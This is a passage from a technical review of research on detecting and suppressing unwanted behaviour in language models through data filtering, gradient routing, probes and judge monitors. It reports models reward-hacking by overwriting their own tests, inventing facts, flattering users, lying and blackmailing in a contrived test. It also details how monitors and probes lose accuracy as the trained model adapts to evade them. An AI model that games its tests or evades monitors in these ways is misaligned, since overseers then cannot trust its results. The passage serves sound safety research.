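The method therefore found the increase in harmful compliance, though a person had to read the clusters to see which ones mattered. The harmful clusters mixed requests with and without formatting instructions, and the researchers don't claim that clustering alone would have revealed the connection. The method also needs answers from the finished model, so a developer can use it only after training.

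Bhalla and colleagues' SAE method predicts the effects of preference data before training. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives more detail on the pairs that weakened refusals in that dataset. In many of them, the prompt used fiction, such as a world called "Cyberia" with no real-world ethics, to excuse a harmful request, and the preferred answer complied. Intervening on this part of the data kept most of the performance gain without the loss of safety. Goodfire argues that a judge reading the data has to guess what a model will learn, while developers can measure it from the model's own activations.

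Kowal and colleagues tested unsupervised discovery on a 33-million-parameter model trained to give malicious answers whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. They compared features learned from the model before and after this training and kept the new ones, without using knowledge of the trigger. Ranking the training examples by these features put the responsible ones near the top, with an average precision of about 0.95. However, the trigger and the malicious answers were both very distinctive, and a real side effect of training may not stand out as clearly.

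### Broad behaviours that filtering did not remove

Rosser and Lee first checked their methods on an easy case. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove. In this test, they used ordinary influence functions, and the activation method was based on how fine-tuning changed the model's activations.

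| Method | Share of removed examples that were bad | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation similarity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The judge did best, probably because risky financial advice is easy to recognise from the text. This counts against Goodfire's argument, at least for behaviour that is visible in the data. Influence functions removed more bad examples than activation similarity but reduced misalignment less, which again suggests that some bad examples contribute more to misalignment than others.

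Rosser and Lee then studied seven behaviours that appeared to increase during the ordinary fine-tuning of OLMo 3 7B. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. To save compute, they trained a small adapter on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the original data. They scored the examples with all four kinds of methods, removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, and retrained.

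Refusal was the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced. For most behaviours, no method was clearly better than removing the same number of examples at random, and some did worse. Filtering with one probe seemed to reduce mentions of ethical theories, but the resulting model had barely learned to act as an assistant.

The result for "your feelings are valid" is particularly surprising. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) contained wording of this kind. The filters removed 2,500 examples, but the model used the phrase as often as before.

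Two further experiments suggest that better rankings wouldn't have helped much. When Rosser and Lee trained only on coding problems, every behaviour except refusal still appeared, although bold text and validation of feelings were less common. They also deleted the bold markers from the training data, but the share of answers using bold didn't fall.

Refusal behaved differently in the coding experiment too. Training on coding problems alone didn't increase it, but it returned when the researchers added the examples that the judge or probe had ranked highest for refusal, so those examples did teach the model to refuse.

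### Was the behaviour already there?

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through weak signals spread over most of the data. Or the model may have learned them earlier as part of an assistant persona, which almost any fine-tuning data can bring out. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 goes through a "mid-training" stage on 100 billion tokens of maths, code, instructions and reasoning. O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, commented that much of this material resembles the fine-tuning data.

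The researchers favour the second explanation. They took answers from the fully fine-tuned model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. For most behaviours, it continued much as the fine-tuned model had. Refusal and validating feelings were the exceptions, so fine-tuning seems to have taught those two. But validating feelings was still hard to filter out, so earlier training can't be the whole explanation.

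The researchers also repeated part of the experiment on a version of OLMo 3 that had not been through mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, and training on a narrow subset reproduced less of the usual behaviour. This supports the idea that mid-training makes filtering harder, though filtering still had less effect than they expected.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Before fine-tuning, the mid-trained model gave a usable assistant answer only 14.5% of the time, so some behaviours may have seemed to increase simply because fine-tuning taught the model to answer the question. Even after the short fine-tuning, only 49% of its answers were usable, compared with 98% for the published model, so filtering might work differently in a fully trained assistant.

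A commenter who tried a quick replication with Claude reported that deleting bold markers did help if done across the right data, not just the coding examples. The commenter also found much more bold text in the model's output before fine-tuning than Rosser and Lee had (69% compared with 29%), possibly because the test questions differed. This makes the bold-text result less certain. Another objection was that the paper's title is too broad, and one of the researchers agreed that the findings don't apply to pretraining, where filtering removes knowledge.

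### When a removable set exists

Engels and Nanda point out that data attribution normally estimates the effect of removing a small amount of data. It suits behaviours that depend on a few examples, but not behaviours that a model can learn from any sufficiently large part of the dataset.

Suppose 2,000 of 25,000 training examples show an unwanted trait, and a filter removes 90% of those 2,000. If each one adds equally to the trait, the filter removes 90% of the effect. If any 200 of them are enough for the model to learn the trait fully, it will still learn it from the 200 that remain. If the trait comes from learning to act as an assistant at all, the model will also learn it from the other 23,000 examples, so removing all 2,000 would not prevent it.

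Engels and Nanda's results for blackmail resemble the second case. They fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the OLMo 3 data, with answers from either the original dataset or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers for 89 of the prompts, all involving refusals, made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a contrived test. Several other small groups of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers had the same effect, so removing any one group would leave others that could teach the behaviour.

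Replacing answers worked and deleting them failed for two small groups of prompts. One group, used to target confusion about the date, had 734 prompts whose answers mentioned dates. The other, used to target blackmail, had 540 prompts involving role-play. After a deletion, the model has no example of how to answer those prompts and seems to fall back on what the remaining answers suggest, whereas a replacement shows it a different way to respond. This may also be why swapping answers worked better than filtering in OLMo 2.

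Engels and Nanda now doubt that the trait passes through answers unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. This effect depends on the two models having started from the same parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The trait may instead pass through mild examples that escape the filter, or the answers as a whole may suggest a persona that includes it.

Outside planted datasets, filtering has worked most clearly on refusal, which it improved in OLMo 2 and reduced in OLMo 3. Refusals may be easier to trace because they depend on a recognisable kind of request, and an answer usually either complies or refuses. In preference data, a single pair can also contain both a compliant answer and a refusal, with a label for which to prefer.

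Before paying to score a dataset, developers can check whether removing some of its examples is likely to prevent the behaviour. They can train only on an unrelated part of the data, such as coding problems, and see whether the behaviour still appears. If it does, removing examples from the rest is unlikely to help, and replacing answers may be a better use of the money. Retraining was the largest cost in Rosser and Lee's project, so one such run could save the cost of several failed attempts at filtering.

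## Whether inferred directions are precise enough to shape reinforcement learning

A developer who filters a dataset can score every example before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at every step, so the developer has to use an activation direction to score each one as it appears, and the score immediately affects training. The scores also have to be accurate from the beginning, when cheating is rare and a flagged answer is much more likely to be a false alarm than actual cheating.

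### Gradient routing without labelled answers

GRAFT needs a monitor that recognises some of the cheating. In July 2026, a researcher described vGROUT, an attempt to do without one, on the LessWrong forum. The project was motivated by the concern that developers may have no reliable labels for the outputs of a system more capable than they are, though they can still write a few examples of cheating. Ward and colleagues cite vGROUT as concurrent work on label-free gradient routing.

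The experiment used Qwen3-4B and the programming problems of Wong and colleagues, where the model can approve its own answer by redefining run_tests(). The researcher took about 20 pairs, each with a cheating and an honest solution to the same problem, and averaged the differences between their activations to get a direction. The researcher planned to use this direction in place of a monitor. Answers that scored as cheating would update only a removable "quarantine" adapter, and a second adapter would stay in the deployed model.

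### A false success

A full training run would have taken more than 40 hours on the single graphics processor available. The researcher cut this to 5 hours by helping the model find the loophole. At each of the first 30 steps, about 28 answers came from the model and 4 were ready-made cheating answers from another source. Routing then seemed to work perfectly:

| Direction used for routing | Cheating after removing the quarantine adapter |
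|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 32.3% |
| Cheating versus honest solutions | 0.0% |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.0% |
| Random | 9.4% |

The third row points to a flaw in the experiment, because a direction made by contrasting vampires with werewolves eliminated cheating just as well despite having nothing to do with programming. The ready-made answers caused the problem. They all cheated, but they also differed from the model's own answers in many other ways, so routing only had to separate another source's text from the model's own. Almost any meaningful direction could do that. The researcher concluded that the added answers should have included an equal number of honest solutions from the same source.

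The vampire direction served as a placebo, made by the same procedure as the cheating direction but from an irrelevant contrast. A random direction, the more common control, would have been misleading here. It left 9.4% of answers cheating, so the cheating direction's effect would have looked specific. The comparison was also uneven, because the random direction lay outside the space the adapters worked in, while the cheating and vampire directions lay inside it.

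The researcher suggests that any meaningful contrast may pick up whatever is most prominent in the model, such as the helpfulness it learned late in training. The researcher also mentions another experiment, in which a direction contrasting top and bottom shelves reduced a model's awareness of being evaluated. Nadaf's main control was a random subspace, so an unrelated but meaningful subspace would have been a harder test.

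Wu and Tang used meaningful controls, for wordiness, formality and code style, and these barely distinguished hacks from other answers. But they tested the controls only as detectors. Their main comparison doesn't include a model trained with one of these control directions in the penalty, the kind of test that exposed the problem in vGROUT.

### The corrected test

The researcher then ran training without the added answers, and saved the model as soon as it had produced at least one honest solution and one hack. This gave a set of the model's own answers on which to test the directions as classifiers. The measure was the F-score with β = 0.5. For precision P and recall R, the general formula is

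F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, while setting it to 0.5 gives precision more weight. With β at 0.5, a detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.78, and one with these figures reversed scores 0.55. Both have an F1 of 0.64. The researcher chose the 0.5 setting because gradient routing can work even when many examples are missed, and because they expected false alarms to do more harm.

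The researcher tried pairs written by hand and pairs generated by the model itself, and measured the direction at four places in the network:

| Where the direction was measured | Hand-written pairs | Model's own pairs | Vampire placebo | Fitted to true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations passed between layers | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Gradients of the weights | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
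| Inside the adapter | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Adapter's output | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The best label-free direction scored 0.45. If precision and recall were equal, that would mean more than half of the flagged answers were not cheating. When measured on gradients, the placebo scored almost twice as high as the hand-written pairs. These scores may be inflated, because the researcher tried several kinds of pairs, including philosophical ones, and reported the best.

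The last column shows that missing labels were only part of the problem. A direction fitted to the true labels reached 0.69 at the best location, but at the adapter's output it did worse than the direction derived from the model's own pairs. A single direction may be too simple to separate these answers reliably, however a developer finds it.

The low scores also partly reflect how rare cheating was. The project's published model *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)* was saved after 10 training steps, when about 6.6% of training answers were hacks. The probe from Wong and colleagues' experiments caught 51% of cheating answers and flagged 9.6% of the others. If half of all answers were cheating answers, its precision would be 84% and its F-score with β = 0.5 would be 0.74. If 6.6% were, its precision would be 27% and its F-score would be 0.30.

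This makes it hard to compare the vGROUT scores with Wu and Tang's AUC of 0.97, since AUC doesn't depend on how common cheating is. The comparison with the placebo is more informative, because all the directions in the table were used to sort the same answers.

### Whether routing needs high precision

In an appendix, Shilov and colleagues varied the rates of both missing labels and false positives in their gradient routing experiment with English and Spanish stories. To simulate a false-positive rate of 20%, for example, they would treat a fifth of the English stories as Spanish. The LessWrong post is therefore mistaken when it says that earlier work on gradient routing varied only the share of missing labels and that nobody had tested false positives.

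Masking's extra damage to English shrank as the classifier got worse, so the results don't suggest that routing needs a more precise classifier than filtering does.

However, the appendix doesn't settle the question for vGROUT. In every run, a tenth of the English text kept its correct labels, and the model trained on it with the reserved parameters switched off. A label-free method has no such reliable set. The label errors were also random, whereas a direction tends to misclassify similar answers in the same way. In addition, the model learned from fixed text instead of its own answers. Ward and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, but they weakened their monitor only by making it miss more hacks.

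The harm to the deployed model depends on the share of honest answers that go to the quarantine adapter, so precision may not be the best measure of it either. With the probe in the example above, this share is 9.6% whether cheating is common or rare. But low precision could cause a different problem when cheating is rare. In that case, 73% of the answers sent to the adapter would be honest, so it might not develop the specialisation in cheating that absorption relies on.

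### Using the direction only to start the adapters

Since the directions were poor classifiers, the researcher tried using them without classifying any answers. The model had the same two kinds of LoRA adapter, one to deploy and one to quarantine, but now every answer trained both. The contrast pairs determined only the adapters' starting values. The quarantine adapter started out oriented towards cheating and the deployed adapter in the opposite direction. The researcher hoped that what the model learned about cheating would collect in the quarantine adapter, and reset that adapter to its starting values after training.

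With both adapters active, the model cheated at a rate of 52.9%. After the reset, the rate fell 63%, to 19.5%, and the model solved 17.2% of problems honestly. If this run started from a model like the published one, which hardly cheated with its quarantine adapter removed, the deployed model still learned to cheat a good deal.

To test whether the orientation mattered, the researcher swapped the signs so that the adapter kept for deployment was oriented towards cheating. If the starting direction controlled which adapter learned to cheat, most of the cheating should have survived the reset. Instead, the model cheated at a rate of 0.22 and solved about 15% of problems.

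The researcher thinks the sign had some effect, because the reversed version did slightly worse on both measures. But the difference in cheating is 0.025, less than one answer in the 32-prompt evaluation. Unless the reversed model cheated much less before the reset, most of the reduction in cheating seems to come from undoing half of what the model learned in training, regardless of which half.

The small scale of the experiments makes small differences hard to interpret. At a true cheating rate of 20%, a test of 32 answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Some of the published rates aren't multiples of 1/32, so they may average several evaluations, but a gap of 2.5 points would still be within sampling error. The runs lasted 30 steps with about 32 answers per step, or about 960 answers in total, while Wong and colleagues' earlier runs used about 51,000.

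The choice of adapter may also have limited the method. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated behaviours less well than the extra units used in GRAFT, and nobody has tried this kind of starting point with those units.

### Putting concept scores into the reward

Wu and Tang used a direction in a way that requires less precision. Their method, Advantage Modification, lowers the reward of answers that score high on the shortcut direction before calculating advantages. A false alarm lowers an honest answer's reward, but these errors can average out over many answers.

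The method first compares each answer's score s with the others in its group:

z = (s − average score) / max(standard deviation, 0.1).

Only answers with a positive z lose reward. Wu and Tang tried an additive penalty and a multiplicative one. For a positive z, the new reward r′ is

additive: r′ = r − αz

multiplicative: r′ = r(1 − ασ(z)),

where α sets the strength and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which lies between 0.5 and 1 when z is positive. Answers with a low score get no bonus, because a bonus could teach the model to lower its score for its own sake.

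A successful hack earns 3.5 points and might have a z of 1. An honest program that runs but fails the tests earns 0.5 points, and keeps them if its shortcut score is below average.

| Strength α | Hack's reward, additive | Hack's reward, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1.62 |

Only the multiplicative penalty with α = 2 makes the hack worth less than an honest failure, which fits the results for Phi-4-mini. With the multiplicative penalty, hacking fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2, while with the additive penalty at α = 2 it was 64.8%. Wu and Tang's related explanation is that the multiplicative penalty falls mainly on answers with high rewards.

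Changing activations along the same direction while the model wrote its answers worked less well, leaving hacking at 72.3%. The multiplicative penalty also preserved more of the model's ability to solve problems honestly than the language-model judge did. When tested without access to the grader, the model trained with the penalty solved 12.0% of problems, compared with 8.1% for the model trained with the judge and 1.2% for the model trained with no intervention. Wu and Tang report one figure per setting, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between runs.

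Because the scores are relative, some answers in a group will usually score above average even if none of them cheats. At α = 2, the multiplicative penalty reduces the reward for these answers to zero or below. Surprisingly, this did little damage when Phi-4-mini trained without access to the grader. It solved 15.0% of problems with the penalty and 15.2% without it. Perhaps the penalties fell on honest answers almost at random, so correct answers still received more reward on average. Conversely, if every answer in a group cheats, those with below-average scores are not penalized.

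The paper describes taking the activations from the last token of the prompt, but then all answers to the same prompt would get the same score and the penalty would have no effect. The activations presumably come from the last token of each answer.

Finding the direction required only the written pairs of sentences, not labelled answers. But Wu and Tang had to know which answers were hacks to pick the shortcut direction over the other two and to choose α. They chose α by measuring hacking in Phi-4-mini. They seem to have used the same settings for the other models, where the multiplicative penalty still worked well. In Qwen3-4B, the model used in vGROUT, hacking fell from 79.0% to 18.1%. A developer might therefore be able to set up the method on a known loophole and reuse it elsewhere, although these models all faced the same kind of loophole.

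Other methods need labels to find the features. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reward Signal for RL* describes a reward based on 20 features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on Qwen3.5-4B. The author found ten helpful and ten harmful features by comparing activations on correct and wrong answers to school math problems. Selecting these features required an answer key, although training the SAE needed no labels.

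The reward scored every token and supplemented the usual reward for a correct final answer. Accuracy rose from 64% to 83%, compared with 76% when the same features were used to score whole answers. Since training also used the answer key, the whole improvement can't be attributed to the features alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reward Signal for RL* also recommends checking that features predict the outcome on new examples before using compute on training. That check needs labels too, though far fewer than one for every answer.

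### Effects on neighbouring behaviour

A direction that reduces its target behaviour is still imprecise if it also changes related behaviours. Bhalla and colleagues measured this with five formatting habits that preference training increased in Llama-3.1-8B: bold text, emoji, horizontal lines, tables and em dashes. They intervened against one habit at a time and counted how often each of the five appeared. Software can find all five by searching the text, so the results didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

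They measured how much of the increase each intervention undid. Suppose preference training raises the share of answers with bold text from 20% to 60%, and the share with tables from 5% to 25%. If an intervention against bold text brings these down to 30% and 10%, it has undone 75% of each increase, so it works well against bold text but isn't specific to it.

Many of the interventions affected habits other than the one they targeted. For example, a simple probe trained to detect one habit acted more like a general detector of heavily formatted text, so filtering tokens with it reduced the other habits too. The same kind of probe did poorly when Bhalla and colleagues used it to shape the reward.

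Filtering and reward shaping with SAE features had narrower effects but removed less formatting. Bhalla and colleagues think both results occur because an SAE may split a broad concept into many specific features, such as one for bold text in web formatting and another for bold text in scientific documents. Choosing a few of these features avoids affecting tables but misses some of the bold text. Including more features would catch more of it, if the developer can find them.

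An overly broad intervention may do no harm when it targets formatting, but the breadth matters more if, for example, a penalty on shortcuts also discourages legitimate simplifications. These experiments used preference training on fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show whether the side effects would grow when a model can keep adapting to the reward.

A precise direction also can't remove much of a behaviour that the training signal didn't cause. Bhalla and colleagues penalised general flattery during preference training, but the model already flattered users heavily before that stage. Increasing the penalty only brought flattery back to roughly its level before preference training, and very strong penalties reduced general performance. Encouraging a playful tone with the same technique was much easier.

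### Rewards made from the model's own confidence

A developer can check a direction against written examples, but rewards based on a model's own confidence or a majority vote among its answers have no outside reference. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied what happens when the majority answer is wrong. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, rewarding answers that agreed with the majority.

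Performance improved at first and then collapsed. The majority answers had become less accurate before the collapse, because each wrong majority made the same mistake more likely in the next round. When the researchers used the answer key to leave out problems with a wrong majority, training stayed stable, so the wrong labels seem to have been the main cause of the collapse.

Wang and colleagues then bought correct answers for 20% of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

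| Source of the reward | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true labels, chosen by their method | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling randomly chosen problems hardly helped, because much of the reward still came from wrong majority votes. The CARE method uses small classifiers to predict which majority votes are reliable. It keeps the votes rated most reliable, gets labels for the problems where a correction would change training most, and drops the rest.

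The researchers measure the effect of a correction by comparing the advantages that the majority vote produces with those that the true label would produce. Suppose five of eight answers say 12 and three say 15. If 15 is correct, the true label reverses every advantage, training the model toward 15 instead of 12. If none of the eight answers is correct, the true label gives them all the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. By this measure, the label is more valuable in the first case, where the distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.7, than in the second, where it is 2.8.

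Dropping the unreliable votes also mattered. When the researchers used the answer key to choose the 20% of problems where labels would help most, but kept majority votes for the rest, the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 39.5%. CARE did better without using the key to choose problems, although its classifiers learned from the labels it had already obtained.

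## What happens when the data or the model shifts

Majority votes became less accurate as training went on, and probes and judges can lose accuracy too. This can happen because the data shifts, or because training changes the model so much that the detector no longer works correctly on it. A developer can check for a shift in the data in advance with a labelled sample of the new text, but a shift in the model appears only during training, and using the detector in the reward can contribute to it.

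### Detectors applied to unfamiliar text

A classifier may respond to style as well as content. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested a filter that selects educational web pages for pretraining. Rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed the filter's decision on about 7% of them, which let in pages it would otherwise have rejected. That filter measures quality, but a safety filter, such as one for hazardous biology, could have the same weakness.

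Safety classifiers built for one setting can also fail in another. *UniGuard* (2026) compared two specialised classifiers, one for checking the actions of AI agents and one for behaviour against a written policy. Each did well in its own setting and worse in the other. A much smaller classifier, designed to work across settings, did well in both.

The largest drop appears in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. The researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using short attack prompts labelled by security experts. They then hid similar requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens, made up mostly of ordinary code.

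| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-average probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

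The linear probe fails because it averages the scores of all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 4 and every other token scores −1. If the request makes up half of a 100-token prompt, the average is 1.5, which is above a threshold of 0. If the same 50 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000, the average is almost −1. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but the harmless tokens still outweighed the request.

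Using only the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but a very long prompt is likely to contain at least one harmless token with a high score. One probe of this kind missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the rolling-average probe averages scores over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average.

Training on long prompts worked slightly better than changing the probe's design, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither remedy solved every problem. The rolling-average probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had reworded, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues therefore suggest using a probe for the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to the language model, which costs more than 10,000 times as much to run.

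### Whether contrast sets transfer better than labels

A contrast set can also have quirks, though it might seem less vulnerable to such changes than a labelled dataset. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B factual questions, sometimes while it played a character such as a flat-earther, and tested whether eight earlier probes could tell its false answers from its true ones.

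One of these probes was built from a contrast set in which the same true statements followed either an honest or a dishonest instruction. It had an AUC of 0.862 on a test where every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed a neutral one, so a probe could do well just by detecting the prompt. When both kinds of answer followed the character prompt, the AUC fell to 0.438, worse than guessing.

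Better training data largely solved the problem. The researchers trained a new probe on simple statements labelled true or false, including some where the prompt called for a wrong answer. In those examples, the true answer disobeys the instruction, so a probe that detected obedience instead of truth would misclassify them. The new probe's AUC was 0.980 when the answers had different prompts and 0.976 when they shared one. But other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for known confounds, yet its AUC was 0.171 when the answers shared a prompt.

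Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compared contrast sets and labels directly in *The Geometry of Lies*, using Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four language models had told in different situations. They had each model play deceptive and honest characters, and used the answers as a contrast set to find a direction. This required no labelled lies, although a language model checked how clearly each answer fitted its role. The direction transferred better than probes trained on a single labelled dataset on three of the four models, but failed on the fourth, Qwen.

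The character direction lost its advantage when probes were trained on more varied labels. With the hardest dataset left out, a probe trained on all the other labelled datasets did about as well as the character direction on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUCs of 0.915 and 0.917. Both figures overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested caught even half of the lies on any model.

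The hardest dataset contains questions about hazardous subjects, where the model lies by denying that it knows the answer. The character direction responded mainly to the wording of the denial. On Llama and Qwen, the direction was no better than random directions at distinguishing lies from honest denials that used exactly the same sentence.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) extracted directions for tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. Some directions also captured the format of the prompts, so one taken from French prompts could make the model give the opposite in French. Others worked more reliably on new formats but had weaker effects on the original one. A developer who tests directions only on familiar prompts might therefore choose one that works less reliably on new formats.

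Probes can fail in these ways even when the model has a general representation of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, including logical, fictional and ethical ones. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but the probes barely beat guessing, with an AUC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked well on all of them, so the model had a general truth direction that the probes trained on narrower data had missed.

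Ying and colleagues could explain nearly all the differences in transfer with one number. For two probe directions w_A and w_B, it is

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the new data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. Directions at right angles can still agree if the activations vary mostly along one axis. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If the variance is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two are uncorrelated, the result is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98.

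The measure predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary angle between the directions. But it requires a probe trained on the new kind of data, so a developer who uses it still has to label some of that data.

### Monitors that scored well before training

In reinforcement learning, the data and the model can shift at the same time. Wong and colleagues studied this in three environments, with ten runs of Qwen3-4B in each. The first was the programming environment where the model could overwrite the tests. In the second, the model answered medical questions and got half the usual reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, it wrote short biographies, and the reward gave so much weight to detail that the model learned to invent facts.

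Developers usually can't train a probe on a hack they haven't seen, so the researchers built most of their probes from other data. For programming they used examples of deception, for medicine a contrast set for flattery, and for biographies a dataset of invented facts. They also trained in-domain probes on labelled answers from models that had already learned each hack. The table shows the AUC of each probe on answers from the environment:

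| Environment | Probe trained on other data | In-domain probe |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Medical questions | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Biographies | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The thresholds didn't transfer well either. A threshold set to make the deception probe give false alarms on 10% of its own validation data gave false alarms on about 40% of programming answers.

Most runs that used the deception probe to penalise programming answers still ended in reward hacking, as did most runs with a penalty from a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, which had classified 86% of answers correctly before training. Simulated monitors with random errors did well, so the number of initial mistakes can't explain the failures. Training lowered the accuracy of the real monitors as the model adapted to them.

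Accuracy before training was also a poor predictor of which judge would work best. GLM 5.1, another language model, started at 85% accuracy, almost the same as Qwen3 235B. But models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

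Checking the result with a different judge may not reveal the problem. In the first three runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges on the same runs fell by 30% to 34%, although the model had never trained against them. The judges probably share some weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The biography probe had a recall of 68% in an earlier test but caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. It isn't clear whether a shift in the data or in the model caused the drop. The paper's main text describes the 68% as recall on the probe's training data, in which case unfamiliar text would partly explain the drop. An appendix describes the test data as answers from the biography environment, in which case it is more likely that the model's answers changed during training.

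### Representation drift

A probe can also lose accuracy when the text stays the same, because training changes the model's activations for it. Wong and colleagues measure this as representation drift. They give the same answer to the trained model and the original model, apply the probe to both sets of activations, and subtract the original model's score from the trained model's. If a hack scores 0.65 with the original model and 0.40 with the trained one, the drift is −0.25. With the 0.48 threshold that Wong and colleagues used for the deception probe, the probe would flag the hack before training but miss it afterwards.

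They compared the drift in several settings:

| Probe and how the researchers used it | Average drift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain, penalty, repeating the runs that supplied its data | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| In-domain, penalty, new runs | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
| Trained on other data, penalty | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |

The in-domain probe was trained on hacks from three earlier runs. When the researchers repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty and the problems in the same order, there was no hacking or drift. In seven new runs, the probe still suppressed hacking well, but drift was about as large as with the deception probe. Good training data for the probe therefore improved the model's behaviour but didn't keep the probe accurate. Repeating a run isn't practical for large models, because the developer would first have to complete it without the probe.

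With the deception probe, the model's activations usually drifted after hacking had become common. The model first learned hacks that the probe would have missed even without drift. So drift was often not the initial cause of failure, though it made the probe less useful for detecting the failure.

The drift was mostly confined to layer 22 of the model's 36 layers, which the penalty's probe read. There was some drift at layer 18, but none at layer 9, and scores at layers 27 and 35 rose slightly. A developer could therefore keep a second probe at another layer for checking only, although the drift might spread to other layers in a larger model or a longer run.

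Developers can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, as several earlier studies did. The score then depends only on the text, so drift in the trained model's representations can't affect it. However, this requires running a second model on every answer, and the trained model can still learn to write hacks that the probe misses.

Screening with a probe also produced no drift, since the model gets no direct penalty for a high probe score. But screening allowed hacks that the probe already missed. Even with perfect labels, four of ten screening runs ended in hacking, because correct answers that also overwrote the tests stayed in the update. With judges, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

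These probes learned from labelled examples, so the drift figures don't directly apply to a contrast-set direction such as Wu and Tang's shortcut direction. But a penalty based on such a direction gives the model the same incentive.

Other kinds of training can rearrange a model's activations too. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Before it, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected flattering lies with an AUC of 0.74. Afterward, the AUC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. This suggests that developers should retest a direction after each stage of training, although the study trained new probes for each version and so didn't measure how well an old probe would work.

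### How strong the signal should be

A weak penalty may not stop hacking, while a strong one gives the model more reason to lower its monitor score. Wong and colleagues measured the strength of the signal by averaging

|monitor penalty| / (format reward + correctness reward)

over the first 20 training steps, before hacking took off.

At that stage there are almost no hacks to flag, so this signal is nearly all false alarms. In the programming environment, the model initially solved about 20% of problems, so an average answer earned 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 points. With false alarms on 9.6% of answers, a 3-point penalty lowers the reward by 0.29 points on average, a ratio of 0.26 to the average reward. At the threshold that gave false alarms on about 40% of answers, the penalty lowers the reward by 1.19 points and the ratio is 1.08, so the monitor influences the reward slightly more than the programming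 task does.

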